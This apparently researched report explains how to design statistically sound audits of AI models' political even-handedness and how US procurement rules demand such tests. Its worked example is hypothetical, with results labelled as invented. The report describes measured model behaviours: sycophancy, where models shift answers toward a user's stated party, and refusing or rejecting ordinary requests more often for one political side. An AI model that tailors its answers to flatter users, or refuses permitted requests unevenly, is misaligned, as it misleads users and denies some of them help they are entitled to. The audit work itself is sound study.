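Giving one model the same prompt nine times samples one system nine times, so the answers show how consistent the model is on that prompt, but not how it would answer other prompts or how other models would answer. Agreement among nine justices is different because nine people reached the same conclusion, even if they influenced one another.

Suppose an auditor measures the gap in quality between the two answers to each mirrored request. The true gap varies between requests with a standard deviation of 20 points, and repeated runs of the same request vary with a standard deviation of 30. With k requests and n runs of each, the standard error of the average gap is

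√(20²/k + 30²/(kn))

| Requests (k) | Runs of each (n) | Pairs of answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 5.1 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 2.9 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.6 points |

Increasing the number of runs from 10 to 100 barely reduces the standard error, because only the second term shrinks. Using ten times as many requests reduces it far more. An auditor who treated the 5,000 pairs as independent would report a standard error of about 0.5 points, less than a fifth of the correct figure.

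Weeber and colleagues avoided this mistake in their hiring experiment. They collected 76,800 answers per model, but these covered only 192 descriptions of applicants, so they grouped the answers by description when calculating the uncertainty. Related prompts should be grouped too. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs of prompts cover 150 topics, and a model that handles one pair about abortion badly may well handle the other eight badly too.

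Many auditors remove the randomness from a model's answers by setting it to give its most probable answer every time. This hides how strongly the model leans, because a model that is 51% inclined to agree with a statement and one that is 99% inclined will both agree in every run. Debevc and colleagues found that the uncertainty reappears when the wording changes, because a model near 51% can switch sides after a trivial rewording.

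To generalise about AI models as a group, an auditor has to treat each model, rather than each answer, as one observation. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* does this in its main test of whether models accommodate Republicans and Democrats to different degrees. The test uses one difference for each of six models and considers every way of reversing the signs of those differences. There are 64 ways, so even if all six models lean the same way, the two-sided probability of so extreme a result by chance is 2 in 64, or about 3%. Collecting more answers from the same six models cannot lower that probability. Adding models would, but if the models learned from much of the same text, they are less independent than the calculation assumes.

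## An audit design that combines the methods

An auditor testing whether a model is partial has to handle selection, refusals, graders and sample size in a single study. The hypothetical audit below, whose results are invented, illustrates how. It tests whether a model helps equally well with Republican-aligned and Democratic-aligned requests. This baseline, equal quality of help, is only one of the rival standards of neutrality.

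### A docket fixed in advance

The auditor draws 300 topics at random from a collection of real political conversations and samples ten requests on each. A writer then produces a mirrored version of every request, which gives 3,000 pairs. Before any model answers, a Democrat and a Republican independently check that the help requested in each pair is comparable and that the two requests are equally provocative. The auditor replaces pairs that fail and reports how many there were, because dropping the most heated disputes would make the sample less heated than real use.

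The docket also includes 600 label swaps, two per topic. The auditor analyses these separately because a gap between them can't be due to a difference in merits.

The auditor then deposits the prompts, exclusion rules and planned analysis with a third party. Otherwise, the auditor could easily drop an awkward topic after seeing the answers and find a way to justify leaving it out.

### Identity and refusals

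For each mirrored pair, the auditor picks one of three openings at random and uses it in both prompts. The user says nothing about politics, claims to be a Democrat or claims to be a Republican. An audit with only anonymous users could miss a great deal. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* compared six models' answers to 500 divisive survey questions with those of voters:

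| Who the user claims to be | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The Republican opening had a much larger effect than the Democratic one, partly because the anonymous answers were already so close to the Democratic ones that they had little room to move left. These were survey answers, and the effect may be different for requests for help, so it is worth testing there too.

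The auditor sends every prompt in a fresh conversation and in random order, so that an unannounced update halfway through affects both sides alike. The auditor also repeats some pairs with different opening lines to check for test awareness.

Each response goes into one of four categories: a full answer, an answer after a disclaimer, a rejection of the request's premise, or a refusal. Premise rejections matter because some models make them very unevenly. In *Poli-Bias*, two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, while no other model did so in more than 2.8%. Leaving out the pairs with refusals or rejections made both Qwen models look much less biased.

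Auditors also have to check the software that detects refusals. In one test in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Llama 3.1 8B refused prompts about North Koreans 1.76 times as often as prompts about Americans. A search that recognised only straight apostrophes missed 20 refusals containing "I can't" with a curly one, which lowered the measured ratio to 1.15. None of the seven automated bias graders identified the disparity, because each was given one response at a time and a polite refusal looks harmless on its own.

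### Graders from both parties

Graders score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it does what the user asked. They see the two answers in a pair in random order. They do not see the model's name or the user's stated identity, and party names are removed where the text still makes sense without them.

Two AI graders score every answer. They come from different developers, neither of which made the model under test. For a random fifth of the mirrored pairs, a Democrat and a Republican also each score both answers. That comes to 2,400 human scores per model, or about 200 hours of work at five minutes each. Having people score all 3,000 pairs would take 1,000 hours.

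### How many pairs the audit needs

Refusals give the simplest calculation. Let d be the difference between the two sides' refusal rates, and let ψ (psi) be the share of pairs in which the model refuses one request and answers the other. Pairs with two refusals or two answers do not contribute to the difference. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent pairs is

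n = [1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − d²)]² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80%, which statisticians call the test's power. Suppose 10% of pairs differ and the auditor wants to detect a gap of 3 percentage points, as when the model refuses only the Republican request in 6.5% of pairs and only the Democratic one in 3.5%. Then

n = [1.96√0.10 + 0.84√0.0991]² / 0.0009 ≈ 870

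Ten pairs about the same topic are not independent, however. With m pairs per topic and a within-topic correlation of ρ (rho), the auditor has to multiply n by the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9

The audit therefore needs about 1,650 pairs instead of 870.

The assumed 10% refusal rate fits some models better than others. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports refusal rates on a test of political even-handedness of 10% for Grok 4.3, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1% for GPT-5.5. The gap between the sides can't be more than twice the overall refusal rate, so for GPT-5.5 it was at most about 2 points on that test. An audit designed to find a 3-point gap in refusals would reveal little about such a model, and the quality scores would matter more.

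### Why "no significant difference" is not neutrality

Suppose a less careful auditor tests only 100 independent pairs. The model refuses only the Republican request in six of them and only the Democratic request in four. The gap is 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 8, so it is not statistically significant. But the data are compatible with a gap of 8 points, and a test this small would miss a true gap of 3 points more than four times in five. If the audit required only a non-significant result, a developer could pass it by running a small test.

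Very large tests have the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own workings, notes that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect will be statistically significant.

An *equivalence test* deals with both problems by reversing the burden of proof. The auditor first states a margin, meaning the smallest gap that would matter. The model passes only if the data rule out gaps of that size or larger in both directions. In practice, this means that the 90% interval for the gap must lie entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each.) If the true gap is zero and the margin is Δ (delta), an 80% chance of passing requires about

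n = (1.645 + 1.282)² ψ / Δ²

independent pairs. A model with a small true gap needs more pairs to pass, because its interval is closer to the edge of the margin.

| What the auditor wants to show | True gap | Independent pairs | With ten pairs per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a gap | 3 points | 870 | 1,650 |
| Any gap is under 3 points | 0 | 950 | 1,810 |
| Any gap is under 3 points | 1 point | 1,540 | 2,930 |
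| Any gap is under 2 points | 0 | 2,140 | 4,070 |

The third row is the reason for using 3,000 pairs, since few models will have a true gap of exactly zero.

Auditors can't derive the margin from statistics. If a model receives a million requests from each side, a 3-point gap in refusal rates means 30,000 more refusals for one side, and some people will find that too many. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points when comparing models, and repeated the test at 3 and 7 to show whether the choice mattered. An auditor could do the same, after asking people from both parties to agree on the main margin.

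Deriving the margin from the results is risky. *Relative Bias* (2025) bases it on how much a set of comparison models differ. If those models vary widely, the margin will be wide and a badly slanted model could pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) states the smallest margin its data would have supported, but treats this figure as a limit on the size of the effect, not as proof of equivalence. That seems the right reading, and the figure is useful to report alongside the result for the margin chosen in advance.

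### A model for topics, sides and graders

A single average can't show whether a gap comes from the AI model, a few topics or the graders. A *hierarchical model* estimates these together. The score that grader g gives to AI model m's answer on topic t is

score = a_m + b_t + c_g + s(β_m + τ_mt + κ_g) + u + e

Here s is ½ for a Republican-aligned request and −½ for a Democratic-aligned one, so the terms in the brackets describe a gap between the sides.

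| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a_m | How good the AI model's answers are overall |
| b_t | How easy the topic is |
| c_g | How generous the grader is |
| β_m | The AI model's average gap in favour of Republican-aligned requests |
| τ_mt | How much the AI model's gap on this topic differs from its average gap |
| κ_g | How much the grader favours Republican-aligned answers |
| u | Whatever is particular to this answer, which all its graders see |
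| e | Remaining noise in this grader's score |

The u term prevents four scores for one answer from counting as four independent answers. To measure refusals, the auditor replaces the score with 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and drops the grader terms. A positive β_m then means that the model refuses Republican-aligned requests more often. The auditor can add the user's stated identity as another term in the brackets.

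*Skewed Score* (2025) develops this kind of joint analysis for AI graders, including a term for graders that favour their own model family. It demonstrates the method on simulated data, so it shows how to run the analysis but not how large these biases are in practice.

The statistical model is called hierarchical because it treats the τ terms as draws from a common distribution and estimates their spread, σ (sigma), from all the topics. This helps because each topic has only ten pairs. Suppose an AI model refuses only the Republican request in three of a topic's ten pairs and treats both requests alike in the other seven. The raw gap is 30 points, but much of it may be luck. If the AI model's gaps vary a lot between topics (σ = 10 points) and average about zero, the estimate for this topic falls to about 16 points. If they hardly vary (σ = 2 points) and average 5 points, it falls to about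 6.

### Reading an invented set of results

Suppose three models each answer the 3,000 mirrored pairs, and each treats the two requests differently in 300 of them:

| | Refused only the Republican request | Refused only the Democratic request | Gap | 90% interval | Spread between topics (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 156 | 144 | 0.4 points | −0.9 to 1.7 | 10 points |
| Model B | 225 | 75 | 5.0 points | 4.0 to 6.0 | 2 points |
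| Model C | 174 | 126 | 1.6 points | 0.6 to 2.6 | 2 points |

Model B fails because its whole interval lies beyond the 3-point margin. Model C refuses Republicans slightly more often, and the gap is statistically significant, but it passes because everyone agreed in advance to tolerate a gap of that size. A reader who prefers a 2-point margin can see from the interval that Model C would have failed under it.

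Model A also passes, with the smallest gap of the three, but its spread between topics is a warning. Grouping the topics shows why:

| Model A's topics | Pairs | Refused only the Republican request | Refused only the Democratic request | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration and gender | 1,000 | 110 | 10 | 10.0 points |
| Policing and foreign policy | 1,000 | 8 | 100 | −9.2 points |
| Everything else | 1,000 | 38 | 34 | 0.4 points |

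Model A favors one side in two-thirds of the docket, but in opposite directions that cancel out in the average. Such a pattern is not unusual. When 10% of pairs differ, a within-topic correlation of 0.1 implies that the true gap has a standard deviation of 10 points across topics. An auditor who uses that correlation to calculate the sample size has already assumed that the model favors one side on individual topics.

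Real audits also find uneven patterns. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how models pass on information about parties' positions. In ordinary conditions, the German parties' scores ranged from 94% to 99%. But in one condition with imperfect information, Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke was 28 points below the others.

The auditor should therefore set a margin for each group of topics as well as for the average, and name the groups in advance. Otherwise, anyone could search the 300 topics and find a group on which a model looks very biased.

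The quality scores need a different kind of caution. Suppose these are the average gaps in points, with negative numbers meaning that the Democratic-aligned answers scored higher:

| | Democratic graders | Republican graders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | −6 | 0 | −3 |
| Model C | −3 | 3 | 0 |

Graders from both parties put Model B's gap 3 points further towards the Democratic side than Model C's, so that comparison does not depend on who is grading. But the claim that Model C has no gap depends on giving the two parties' graders equal weight, which in the hierarchical model is the assumption that the κ terms average zero. If every grader, human or AI, undervalued Republican-aligned answers by 2 points, all the AI models would appear to lean 2 points further left than they do, and the error could not be detected from the scores.

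These scores also leave out the requests that each model refused, so the auditor should always report them together with the refusal rates.

### Who could run it

A developer has everything the audit needs, but would be marking its own work. An outside research group could do most of it with ordinary paid access to the model, since 3,600 pairs require only 7,200 answers. It would have trouble with the rest:

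| What the auditor needs | Why | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version of the model | An update during the audit would mix two models | Developer, and outsiders if the developer keeps old versions available |
| The consumer product's instructions and tools | Users get the model together with these | Developer, unless it publishes them |
| Recent political requests | To draw a realistic docket | Developer, while outsiders have public collections such as WildChat |
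| Notice of updates | To know when to repeat the audit | Developer |

The audit does not require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which developers guard closely.

A government agency could demand this access, but the party in power has an interest in the result. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the US government's centre for AI safety, officially an independent division of the Commerce Department, were informally reporting to an office of the White House. An auditor of party neutrality should not answer to either party. The best auditor may be a university or non-profit group with overseers from both parties. The developer would give it a fixed version of the system and a sample of requests with personal details removed, and should have no power to block publication.

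### What the US government asks vendors to show

Companies that sell language models to the US government already have to address neutrality. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14319—Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) set out two "unbiased AI principles" for models that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires nonpartisan tools and forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

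As director of the White House budget office, Vought (2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies in the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. At a minimum, a vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. For more sensitive uses, an agency can also ask for the methods and results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo advises agencies not to demand model weights where possible. It exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

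Agencies have since written their own versions. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains one of the most specific. Under its contract clause, a system will not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. The contractor must test for bias, with prompt pairs where feasible, and recheck compliance every year. A contractor that fails to fix a problem can lose payments or the contract. The clause describes the test prompts as contractor-provided, government-approved and government-defined, so it is unclear who writes them.

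The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, has loosened its wording. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, its clause took effect on October 19, 2026 without an earlier draft's ban on partisan judgements. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government may run its own automated tests for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content".

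Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that the clause still lets the government ask for test methods tied to the unbiased AI principles. In the same article, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Her objection is strong, because a test can't be fair to vendors if nobody has defined what it measures. Automated tests also bring back every problem with AI graders.

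The Pentagon's October 20 memo takes a third approach. It makes compliance mandatory but gives buyers template language they can adapt to each purchase, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

The audit would meet some of these requirements and leave others untouched:

| Requirement | Would the audit meet it? |
|---|---|
| Basic documents and a feedback channel (Vought) | No, the vendor has to supply these separately |
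| Results and methods of bias tests, if the agency asks (Vought) | Yes |
| Prompt-pair tests and yearly checks (Department of Energy) | Yes, if the department approves the prompts and the vendor repeats the audit |
| Neutral answers when nobody asks for a viewpoint (Department of Energy) | Only in part, because most of the docket asks for help with one side |
| Accuracy and acknowledged uncertainty (executive order) | No, this needs separate fact-checking |
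| No intentional partisan judgements (executive order) | No, unequal treatment does not show intent |

In other respects the audit is stricter than the rules. Neither Vought's memo nor the Energy Department's clause sets a margin, a sample size or a standard for graders. A vendor could test 100 pairs with its own model as the grader, find no significant difference and submit that as its bias evaluation. An agency that wanted stronger evidence could ask for the margin, the number of independent topics and the refusal counts for each side. The vendor could provide all of these without revealing how its model works.
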